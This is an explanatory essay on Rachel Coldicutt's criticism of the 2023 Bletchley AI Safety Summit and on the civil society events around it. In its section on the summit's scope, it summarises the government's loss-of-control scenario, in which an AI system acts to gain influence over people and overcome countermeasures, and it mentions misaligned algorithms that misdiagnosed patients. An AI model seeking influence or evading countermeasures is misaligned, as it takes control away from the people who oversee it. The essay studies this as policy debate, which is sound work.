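# Rachel Coldicutt and Careful Industries on the 2023 AI Safety Summit

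## What the summit covered, and the government's reasons

Rachel Coldicutt is a researcher and strategist who works on the social effects of new technology. She founded and runs Careful Industries, a consultancy that does research, policy development and training. According to her speaker biography in Nexer Digital's *Rachel Coldicutt*, she was previously the founding chief executive of Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, after almost twenty years of technology work for companies including the BBC, Microsoft and Channel 4. In 2023 Careful Industries had a sister organisation called Promising Trouble, a social enterprise that worked on community power in technology, and the two used the joint name Careful Trouble. Coldicutt told New Constellations that money from the consultancy went into the social enterprise, which was trying, among other things, to work out how to bring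 free internet to social housing in South London. Promising Trouble closed around the start of 2025, and the team announced in Careful Industries' *Noticings 12* (2025) that it would carry on under the consultancy's name.

In the autumn of 2023, Rachel Coldicutt objected to the UK government's plans for the first AI Safety Summit, which the government had deliberately made narrow in scope. *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023) argued that AI safety is mainly an issue of power and influence, though technologists tend to treat it as a puzzle for technologists to solve. It also argued that the government had planned a closed event with little room for challenge. Her team organised a free event, the AI and Society Forum, for the day before the summit opened.

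### A summit about the frontier

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised that countries, technology companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. It also noted that a week earlier dozens of leading experts had compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons.

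Those experts had signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May. They declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field use the term "existential risk" for the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom Sunak had received in Downing Street in May. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked governments to address both the risk of extinction and immediate problems such as misinformation.

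National ambition was also a factor. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), delivered five days after the announcement, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual home.

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Its subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time that meant mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer counts once others have overtaken it.

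The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 research paper by authors from AI developers and policy organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. The authors defined frontier AI as foundation models that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". (Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that people can adapt it to many different tasks.) They excluded narrow AI, which is designed for one task or a small set of tasks. The government defined the frontier by capability rather than danger, and it included some narrow systems.

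Officials drew the resulting scope as a two-by-two grid. One axis ran from narrow to general AI and the other showed the potential for harm.

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher potential for harm** | In scope: narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | In scope: frontier AI, such as the most advanced large language models |
| **Lower potential for harm** | Out of scope: low-risk narrow systems | Out of scope: foundation models below the frontier |

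The government picked out two kinds of risk within the two upper boxes. Misuse meant someone with bad intentions getting help from AI, for instance with a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control meant advanced systems no longer acting in line with human values and intentions. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, described two ways this could happen. People might hand over increasingly important decisions, because AI is cheaper or because competitors are doing the same, until it becomes too costly or risky to take back control. Or a system might act to gain influence over people, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

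Loss of control is the item on this agenda closest to existential risk. Much of the rest, such as more effective cybercrime, is familiar harm on a larger scale, so it would be wrong to describe Bletchley as a summit on human extinction.

The diagram does not include hiring tools that discriminate or medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Such tools are narrow and lack the "dangerous capabilities" that a model for bioengineering might have, so they presumably belong in the low-risk box no matter how many people they hurt. Yet the discussion paper cites medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients in the United States and recommendation algorithms that had increased the consumption of extremist content. It calls these systems misaligned, the same word it uses for the advanced systems of the future. It also suggests treating discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment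 problem, since the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The paper was not a statement of policy, but the government's own researchers clearly saw less difference between the two kinds of harm than the diagram implies.

### The case for a narrow agenda

Sunak set out his reasons at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement, then said that nobody needed "to be losing sleep over" this risk at present and that some experts thought it would never arise. He argued that leaders still had a duty to act before the uncertainty was resolved, because the consequences would be very serious if the risk did arise and many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it.

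That is a respectable argument, and the same reasoning justifies spending on pandemic preparedness in years without a pandemic. But it doesn't settle how much attention an unlikely disaster deserves compared with a certain but smaller harm. According to the discussion paper, many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and some thought the whole subject distracted from present harms, while many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. Experts also disagreed about biological weapons. No study had yet established whether a chatbot helped a would-be attacker more than a web search did.

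The government also argued that the risks were new and that even the companies could not predict them. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, wrote in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that developers had used 100 million times more computing power to create GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, than to create a landmark image-recognition model a decade earlier. He added that the next generation was rumoured to involve another hundredfold increase in investment, and that nobody knew what such models would be able to do. The discussion paper likewise says that researchers could predict fairly well how a model's average performance would improve with more computing power and data, but not which specific abilities it would gain, and that users often discovered abilities the developers had missed.

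Until then, only the companies that built these models had tested them for safety, and those companies were competing with each other. Sunak and Clifford both said that the firms should not be "marking their own homework". Sunak added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. He used this to argue for public expertise rather than for law. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The government had already put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce to build the expertise first.

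Another reason for the summit was that AI risks cross borders. A company may train a model in one country and sell it in another, and an attacker can use it from a third, so no state can deal with the risk alone. Sunak therefore invited China, despite some opposition at home, arguing that a serious strategy has to try to engage all the leading AI powers. No existing body was quite suited to this. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that UK officials saw the other international forums as either concerned mainly with different questions or made up of advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, belonged to none of the three main forums, the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

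This is the strongest part of the government's case, although the G7 countries had already published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, through what they called the Hiroshima process. So another forum was dealing with the most capable systems, but it did not include China or most of the developing world.

The government insisted that it did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or the loss of jobs to automation. It thought other processes were better placed to handle them: the OECD, the Global Partnership, the Council of Europe and the G7 abroad, and at home the work that followed its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. A summit that covered everything would duplicate this work, and the government wanted a small, focused discussion, originally with about 100 participants. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, called the choice of frontier AI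 understandable given how unusual the technology was, but added that policymakers should not neglect the problems of older AI systems.

How good this answer was depends on the state of those other processes, several of which were unfinished. The Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty on AI and human rights. Ministers had also referred the everyday harms to the UK's domestic process, which was waiting for the summit even though the summit was about something else. In *Policy Updates* (2023), on the summit's website, the UK government said it would respond to the consultation on its white paper later in the year so that it could take account of the summit's results.

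### What the summit produced

On the opening day, the governments agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, backed it along with the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later.

The signatories first noted that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human rights among the matters that need attention, and wrote that "all of these issues are critically important". They then turned to frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

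The countries welcomed other forums' efforts on everyday harms, but for frontier risk they set their own agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and developing policies in each country, including tools for safety testing. This agenda was not binding, since the countries "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" companies to be open about their plans.

Participants also discussed present-day harms. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that they wanted current risks tackled with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as those at the frontier. US Vice President Kamala Harris made the point more sharply in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, as CSIS reported, "is that not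 existential for him?"

The most practical agreement came on the second day and had fewer parties. Ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies or company divisions, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. China is not listed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described an agreement among "like-minded governments", although the new forum had been justified by the need for a global conversation. The companies voluntarily agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

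Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to do the testing. Its remit was, on paper, wider than the summit's. Sunak had promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio would chair it, and a panel of experts from the participating countries would advise. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body through which governments establish what climate scientists agree on.

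A week after the summit, Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, told Parliament that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person one after a year. The participants left their more ambitious ideas to those meetings. Several had suggested that the companies' voluntary promises would eventually have to become law, and one proposal was that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe.

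## Coldicutt's case against the summit

Coldicutt published *AI Safety is a Social Problem* on 7 October 2023, less than four weeks before the summit. She wrote it largely to announce the AI and Society Forum, and her criticisms of the summit take up only a few paragraphs. She focused on who has the power to decide what counts as safe and who is absent from those decisions. She did not deny that extreme risks from AI are real, and she left a detailed critique of the summit's focus for later.

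### Safety and power

Coldicutt argued that people treat AI safety as a technical puzzle because those who care most about technologies tend to be technologists, who use the tools they have. She cited that day's Financial Times, where, by her account, the columnist John Thornhill had regretted the lack of a "political Alan Turing" to "crack the code" of safety. Turing was the mathematician who helped to break German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Coldicutt replied that social safety was a question for the whole of society, not a job for "a lone male hero".

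A cipher has a correct solution that settles the matter once someone finds it, but with AI, people also have to decide whose safety counts, how much risk is acceptable and who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. Still, Thornhill had asked for a *political* Turing, so he presumably saw that the problem wasn't purely technical. Her reply is a stronger argument against the idea of a single brilliant rescuer than against Thornhill.

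A month earlier she had sent a House of Lords inquiry an example of what she meant. In 2020, when exams were cancelled during the pandemic, the authorities used an algorithm to work out A-level results, the grades that decide university places in England. In *How will AI large language models shape the future*, Coldicutt and McGrath (2023) described how such a decision continues to affect young people long after the algorithm has gone out of use. No test for dangerous capabilities would have flagged that system, because the damage came from the decision that officials used it to make.

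Many specialists shared her view. Researchers at the Edinburgh Futures Institute pointed out that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce planned to achieve safety by hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and noted that large AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. After the summit, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* described AI as "not solely a technical matter", though the academies wanted action on both existential risk and immediate harms.

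But part of the problem is a technical puzzle. Scientists have to run tests to find out whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, and public participation can't replace those tests. Coldicutt's argument is strong on what a society should do with the results, but it barely addresses the testing.

Coldicutt then turned to the worldwide approach to governing AI that the UK government and others wanted. She wrote that success would bring them "global-scale power". Besides restraining a technology, whoever wrote the rules could operate outside "existing social contracts" and set new norms. A social contract is, roughly, the understanding by which people accept a government's authority in return for protection and some say in how it rules. A global AI regulator would have no voters to remove it if it regulated badly, as British voters can remove their government.

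This worry had some basis in 2023. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that the Prime Minister was presenting Britain as a possible home for a global regulator. The summit didn't create one, however. The Bletchley Declaration wasn't binding, and each country kept its own laws. The testing plan is closer to what she feared, because a small group of governments and companies agreed among themselves how to check the world's most advanced models. But the absence of global rules also leaves power with the companies that build the models. Her argument therefore counts more against unaccountable global rules than against global rules in general, and the post doesn't explain what accountable ones would look like.

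### Who was in the room

Coldicutt's claim about the launch press release is correct. Apart from Sunak, the UK government quoted executives from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI company Faculty, but nobody from a university, charity or union. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did say that the summit would bring academia and civil society together with government and industry. In their evidence to the Lords, Coldicutt and McGrath had already called the failure to engage civil society and the wider research community "undemocratic and unrepresentative". More than 100 organisations later complained of a closed event dominated by big technology firms, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported.

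By the time the summit opened, the guest list looked quite different from the press release. The UK government named 46 organisations under "academia and civil society" and 40 from industry. The 46 included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all well-known critics of the AI industry, so the government did not shut out academics and civil society altogether. Coldicutt herself mentioned that the list had apparently grown, and doubted only that the organisers would welcome any challenge.

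The figure of 46 overstates civil society's presence, though. At least seventeen of the organisations are universities or parts of universities. Several others, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, campaign on extreme risks and so already agreed with the summit's choice of subject. The heading also covers the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that is also on the industry list. Neither belongs to civil society as Coldicutt defined it, "the space between the market and the state". The list contains no trade union and omits both Careful Industries and Promising Trouble. Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

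Outsiders also could not check any of this well in advance. The update log on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) shows that officials added the list of attendees on 31 October, the day before the summit began.

The government's other answer was a set of preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the trade body for technology companies. UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023) had already reported these plans in September, but Coldicutt's post didn't mention them. Tech Monitor presented the events as a response to fears that large companies would shape the agenda, and reported that Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan would meet civil society groups.

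The UK government called the programme an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue", which is a generous description. The British Academy's contribution was a private roundtable on 12 October, according to its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, and learned societies and trade bodies are not an obvious way to reach warehouse workers or benefit claimants. The timing matters more, because officials had published the summit's scope on 25 September, before the roundtable took place. The British Academy's guests could still influence what participants said about frontier AI, and the UK government credited the events with helping the discussion at Bletchley, but the guests met too late to have much say in whether frontier AI should be the subject.

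Coldicutt's guess about the atmosphere was too pessimistic, since at least one critic got a hearing. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, criticised the summit from inside it on the second day, making much the same complaint as Coldicutt. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she called the companies' new voluntary commitments on testing fragile. She said that people who represent public interests should drive the conversation, and she hoped the next summits would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". Fran Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was also on the list, told PoliticsHome afterwards that the summit "wasn't fundamentally about technology or regulation, but about people".

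The government admitted professional critics to the summit but left out the organisations that workers and other affected people run for themselves. The charge of exclusion is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests, but still serious.

### What the government wanted from it

Coldicutt expected the summit to be less about the detail of governing technology than about "geopolitics and attracting big business to the UK". She cited speculation that ministers hoped a new AI Safety Institute would make "Brexit Britain" matter in technology.

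Ministers were fairly open about their commercial interest. In the launch announcement, the UK government said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely". It also listed the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. In his London Tech Week speech, Sunak spoke of making the country "the best place in the world for tech". Afterwards, a minister said in a statement that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The speculation about an institute also turned out to be right.

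None of this shows that safety was a pretext. A government can want investment and still worry about biological weapons, and some of what Coldicutt called geopolitics was necessary for the summit's stated purpose, since Britain could not have brought China and the United States together without it. The summit's results also count against her case. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, credits Bletchley with setting up the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. The agreement that governments should help test models before release was also a fairly detailed piece of technology governance, even though it was voluntary.

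She presented her remark about Sunak himself as conjecture, saying that "an extremely cynical person" might suspect that his sudden interest in technology had to do with jobs after the election. The writer Calum Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers*, mentions members of the opposition Labour Party who also said that Sunak was using the event to look for his next job. Neither offered evidence of his motives. A later job with a technology company wouldn't be evidence either, because former prime ministers get such offers whatever they did in office.

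### A scope both vague and specific

Coldicutt complained that the official guidance was somewhere between "vague and extremely specific", which she took as a sign that its writers weren't sure what they were talking about. She singled out two labels in the scope diagram, "dangerous capabilities" and "cutting-edge LLMs" (large language models), neither of which was a technical term as far as she knew.

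The government's own guidance supports the charge of vagueness. The UK's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concedes that AI safety has no universally agreed definition, then offers one that covers deliberate and accidental harm to anyone from a single person to the whole world. A biased hiring tool would easily qualify, yet the diagram seems to leave it out. The paper explains that it includes some narrow systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. That is sensible, but it also means that one of the diagram's two axes, narrow versus general AI, was a poor guide to danger.

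Coldicutt was only partly right about the vocabulary. The July 2023 research paper behind much of the summit's focus had used "dangerous capabilities" in its definition of frontier AI, so the phrase did have a technical use, though a recent one. AI developers had also helped to spread the phrase, which fits her larger argument. CSIS disagreed with her outright and described the government as "precise" in its focus on foundation models at the research frontier. Both judgements are probably fair, because the central case was clear enough despite its unclear boundaries.

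In practice, the discussion went beyond the diagram. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, had criticised the attention to existential risk. He said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the Bletchley Declaration because it covered a much broader range of risks than he had expected, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

### Before and after the post

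Coldicutt was more dismissive of advanced AI in her evidence to the Lords than in the post. She and McGrath wrote of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "conscious machines are the preserve of Hollywood rather than computing labs". This misses the point, because AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks as well as a person, whether or not it is conscious, and neither of the government's routes to loss of control depends on consciousness. They also classed large language models as narrow AI, arguing that these models only find patterns in the data available to them. The government put the same models at the general end of its diagram. The government's classification was better even in 2023, when a single model could already translate, write code and summarise a contract, and the case for it has grown stronger since.

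The rest of the evidence has held up better, and it includes the positive proposals that the post lacks. Coldicutt and McGrath warned that companies were training their models mostly on English text, which disadvantaged people who use other languages. They objected that the government had left environmental harm out of its AI white paper, although training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had used an estimated 700,000 litres of water. They also argued that regulators usually wait until a harm is widespread, when it is hard to undo. They wanted the government to describe good uses of AI rather than try to list every possible harm in advance, and they recommended the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a model. Its five principles include protection from discrimination by algorithms and the option of a human alternative. Their case for acting before harm is obvious resembles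 Sunak's case for acting on extreme risks.

The Lords committee agreed with part of this argument in its February 2024 report. According to Greenberg's *House of Lords Warns UK Could Miss Out on AI Goldrush*, the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. It also thought that government policy focused too narrowly on safety, and it called for action on near-term risks to society. But Research Live's *UK 'too focused on safety' in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024) shows that the committee's main worry, unlike Coldicutt's, was missed opportunities.

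Coldicutt (2024) took a harder tone in *AI Safety Is a Narrative Problem*, a Harvard Data Science Review article that criticised talk of "p(doom)", the probability that a speaker gives to an AI catastrophe. The blog jmason.ie (2026) reproduces a passage in which she calls such talk a narrative trick that conceals "a bid for power". She accused Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of asking for regulation of a future catastrophe while ignoring current copyright abuses and misinformation. She also recalled a public session in Cambridge at which Geoffrey Hinton spoke expertly about neural networks but admitted he knew little about politics or regulation. The University of Glasgow's *AI narratives* (2024) summarises her remedy as more social, cultural and media literacy, so that people can judge what the powerful tell them.

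In 2023 Coldicutt had said that technologists misunderstand the problem. Now she was saying that some of them profit from the misunderstanding, which is a bigger claim and needs more evidence. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) provides some of that evidence. It analyses the public safety statements of leading AI companies and concludes that their writing about safety helps to consolidate their legitimacy. But a warning can serve the interests of the person who gives it and still be true. The theory also fits Altman, who runs a company that would be subject to the rules, much better than Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023 and did not gain in the same way by alarming people.

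Coldicutt doesn't appear to have changed her mind since. In November 2024 she made "the case for progressive tech policy in the UK" in her newsletter, *Just enough Internet*, using a variant of her slogan from after the forum about serving 8 billion people rather than 8 billionaires. A month later she criticised "technology heroism" in British politics. In February 2025 she added a practical proposal, an advocacy body for progressive people who work in technology, and by April she was asking readers to help design it. By 2026 she was writing more about AI in offices and public services, including the loss of skills and the spread of form-filling.

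## The forum, the fringe and the open letters

Civil society groups made four main attempts to widen the discussion in the week of the summit. Coldicutt's organisations led only one of them.

| | Date (2023) | Who ran it | Part played by Coldicutt's organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI and Society Forum** | 31 October | Promising Trouble | Produced the event |
| **AI Fringe** | 30 October to 3 November | Partners from industry, universities and civil society | Promising Trouble contributed to a chapter of the paper that followed |
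| **Open letter to Sunak** | 30 October | TUC, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group | No confirmed signature |
| **Statement from inside the summit** | 1 November | Twelve organisations and individuals who attended | Not signatories |

### The AI and Society Forum

In Careful Trouble's *2023 in review* (2023), Coldicutt recalled that Promising Trouble planned and held the Forum in just under a month. They held it at the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London. In *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, Coldicutt (2023) counted 150 people, 40 contributors and 18 sessions.

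Tickets to the AI and Society Forum were free. According to the booking page, the organisers released them in batches, with allocations for campaigners, think tanks, academics, funders and businesses. They wanted to make room for people under-represented at the summit and the events around it. Coldicutt had promised a day for those without big institutions behind them, including "experts by experience", people who know a problem because they have lived through it.

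The sessions dealt with racial bias and stereotyping, automation in education, labour organising, global inequality and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Speakers also discussed how large language models were affecting immigration decisions and benefit claims, according to Careful Trouble's *AI for Public and Planetary Benefit*. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who studies the data behind AI systems, gave a keynote. Coldicutt linked its themes to a paper Birhane had just co-written, on how hateful content can increase as the huge datasets used for generative AI grow. Birhane was therefore discussing the same broad family of models as the summit, but a harm already in the training data.

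Ed Husic, Australia's Minister for Industry and Science, came in the afternoon for what Coldicutt called "a side conversation". The Forum's slogan was that AI should work for 8 billion people, not 8 billionaires, and Careful Trouble sold it on T-shirts to raise money for Save the Children's Gaza appeal. The slogan makes a good point about who gains from AI, but it is less useful on the summit's own subject, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen would endanger everyone, including billionaires.

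### An alternative agenda for Bletchley

The most direct reply to the government came from Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data and AI. It ran a 45-minute workshop on what the summit should have discussed. Freeguard (2023) explained in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that the organisers started with twelve "governance challenges" that a House of Commons committee had identified, from bias and privacy to existential risk, and added four of their own.

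Participants felt that the committee's list was about things rather than people. They suggested eight more topics, including hidden labour and "snake oil", and then voted. The five winners were people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth, none of which came from the committee's list.

The participants passed over bias and privacy as well as existential risk, preferring to talk about who makes the decisions and who benefits. This is close to Coldicutt's argument that AI safety is a matter of power. But the participants were not a neutral sample. Freeguard printed fifteen closing comments, which suggests a small group, and everyone in it had chosen to attend an event that Coldicutt had advertised on that premise.

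Each of five groups then drafted the headline it wanted from its ideal summit, along with the work needed before and after:

- The people power group discussed citizens' juries and companies run as cooperatives.
- The equity group wanted open foundation models, computing power as a basic utility and "big tech becoming public tech".
- The democracy group wanted a treaty on regulatory standards, and talked about a non-military "NATO for AI".
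- The regulatory capture group wanted the government to publish a human rights framework for AI and put people and the planet ahead of shareholders' profits.
- The economic growth group wanted everyone to share in the growth and to get some time back from work.

A government could publish a human rights framework within months, but turning big technology companies into public ones would mean rebuilding an industry, and the group had no time to work out how to do that.

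Very little seems to have come of this agenda. The groups did not merge their ideas into a single document, and neither Freeguard nor Coldicutt mentioned sending anything to the government. It would have been too late anyway, because officials had already published the summit's programme and the delegates met the next morning. In mid-November Coldicutt wrote that her team was "working out what's next". A week later, Careful Trouble complained that a House of Lords hearing on large language models had too few civil society witnesses, and pointed to the Forum as proof that there were plenty of people to ask. This was a fair use of the Forum, which showed whom the government could have invited but did not produce a detailed alternative policy.

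### The AI Fringe

The organisers of the AI Fringe described their programme as a "complement" to the summit. They held talks at the British Library and elsewhere, and aimed to bring together industry, civil society and academia, give under-represented communities a platform and help organisations use AI. A paper that the AI Fringe published in early 2024 lists 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture and Workday as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, but not Promising Trouble.

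Relations with the government were friendly. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan opened the week with a speech, and Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, joined a panel on the last day. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also spoke. Anyone who thought companies had too much influence at Bletchley would have found some of the same companies at the British Library, though these sessions were open to the public.

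The Fringe's most unusual feature was the People's Panel on AI, which Connected by Data organised. The week before, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) had promised twelve randomly selected members of the public, and eleven took part. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and debated what they had learned with the help of professional facilitators. They made seven recommendations:

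1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities across society.
4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps with a dedicated tax that employers would pay.
5. A continuing national conversation, in which the Panel itself would stay on.
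6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through something like an aircraft's black box, which investigators could open when things go wrong.

In their first recommendation, the panellists gave citizens a place on the global body. This partly fills a gap in Coldicutt's post, which had not described accountable global rules. The panellists did not explain how to choose those citizens, or why China or the United States would accept their decisions.

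When the panellists imagined 2028 going well, they pictured AI bringing progress in cancer research, personalised education and more freedom for people with limited mobility. A facilitator reported that some of them left with fewer fears than they had when they arrived. The panellists still wanted laws with real penalties, and one asked how anyone could regulate without "repercussions".

The Panel is decent evidence that people who know little about AI can make specific proposals within a working week, which weakens any claim that the subject is too technical for them. It was also the only one of these efforts to choose ordinary people at random, though eleven people can't speak for the country, and they did not agree on everything. The idea has lasted. *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a workshop in Geneva on linking a similar process to the AI summit planned there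 for 2027.

### What civil society asked for in the Fringe paper

Promising Trouble was one of six contributors to the paper's civil society chapter. The others were the Ada Lovelace Institute (which edited it), Colorintech, Connected by Data, the Institute for the Future of Work and the Open Data Institute. There is a disclaimer against attributing the views to any single organisation, so the chapter shows what Coldicutt's organisation was willing to work on with others rather than its exact position.

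The contributors' main demand was for an Act of Parliament that would give regulators the power to obtain information about AI systems and enforce their own decisions. It would also place legal duties on everyone who develops, deploys or uses the technology, and give people a simple way to complain. The contributors argued there was "strong evidence" that voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit do not make companies put safety first.

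They thought the new AI Safety Institute's focus on frontier AI was too narrow, and worried that the institute would study models only in the laboratory, when many risks appear only once a hospital or government department uses a model. A test of a chatbot's general abilities, for instance, would not show what happens when officials use it to advise people on their pensions.

The chapter also includes calls for a bill on AI in employment and for employers to consult staff and their representatives. The contributors asked for public datasets, compulsory transparency about AI in public services and long-term funding for civil society organisations. That funding would benefit the people who asked for it, but they had a point when they wrote that much of the work on show at the Fringe depended on goodwill, since charities can't follow AI policy as closely as a company with a full-time policy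 team.

### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The coordinators were Connected by Data, Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, and the TUC, the federation of most British trade unions. Signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The union federations gave the letter much of its weight. One of them, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries, according to Computer Weekly.

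The signatories told Sunak that he had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They gave the examples of an algorithm firing somebody, a lender profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces relying on discredited predictions. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". The letter focuses on who should take part, without saying what they should decide or demanding binding regulation.

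It is unclear whether Coldicutt signed the letter. The lists of notable signatories from the TUC, Computer Weekly and Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, omit her, Careful Industries and Promising Trouble, but all three lists are selective. The letter's organisers were her allies, since Cantwell-Corn wrote that all three coordinating organisations would speak at the Forum the next day.

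Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Clifford had already blamed the short guest list on the small venue. The venue's size explains why most groups could not attend, but not why no trade union was on the list.

The letter worked as publicity. A log called *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* has 49 entries, including the Financial Times, Associated Press and the BBC's evening news. Only about 4,600 people visited the letter's website, so most of the audience presumably read or heard the argument through journalists.

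### The statement from inside the summit

On the first day at Bletchley Park, twelve of the organisations and experts attending signed a statement, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). AI Now signed both this statement and the open letter. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed the statement, so an organisation could evidently worry about catastrophe and want action on present-day harms too.

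The insiders made the most detailed legal demands. They wanted governments to start by enforcing the laws they already had, then to require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use. They also called for legal liability when things go wrong and for regulators with the power to impose sanctions. They shared Sunak's objection to companies marking their own homework but, unlike him, saw no reason to wait before legislating, because they thought a decade of evidence on existing systems already justified basic legal protections.

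The signatories had the better argument on present-day harms. A government can require an employer to explain an automated dismissal without knowing what the next generation of models will be able to do. The signatories' case was weaker on frontier models, where scientists were still unsure how to test for the most dangerous abilities.

The signatories conceded that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for everyone AI affects. Working from inside was awkward because their presence helped the government call the summit inclusive. Critics have made similar complaints since. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a later summit at which "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality".

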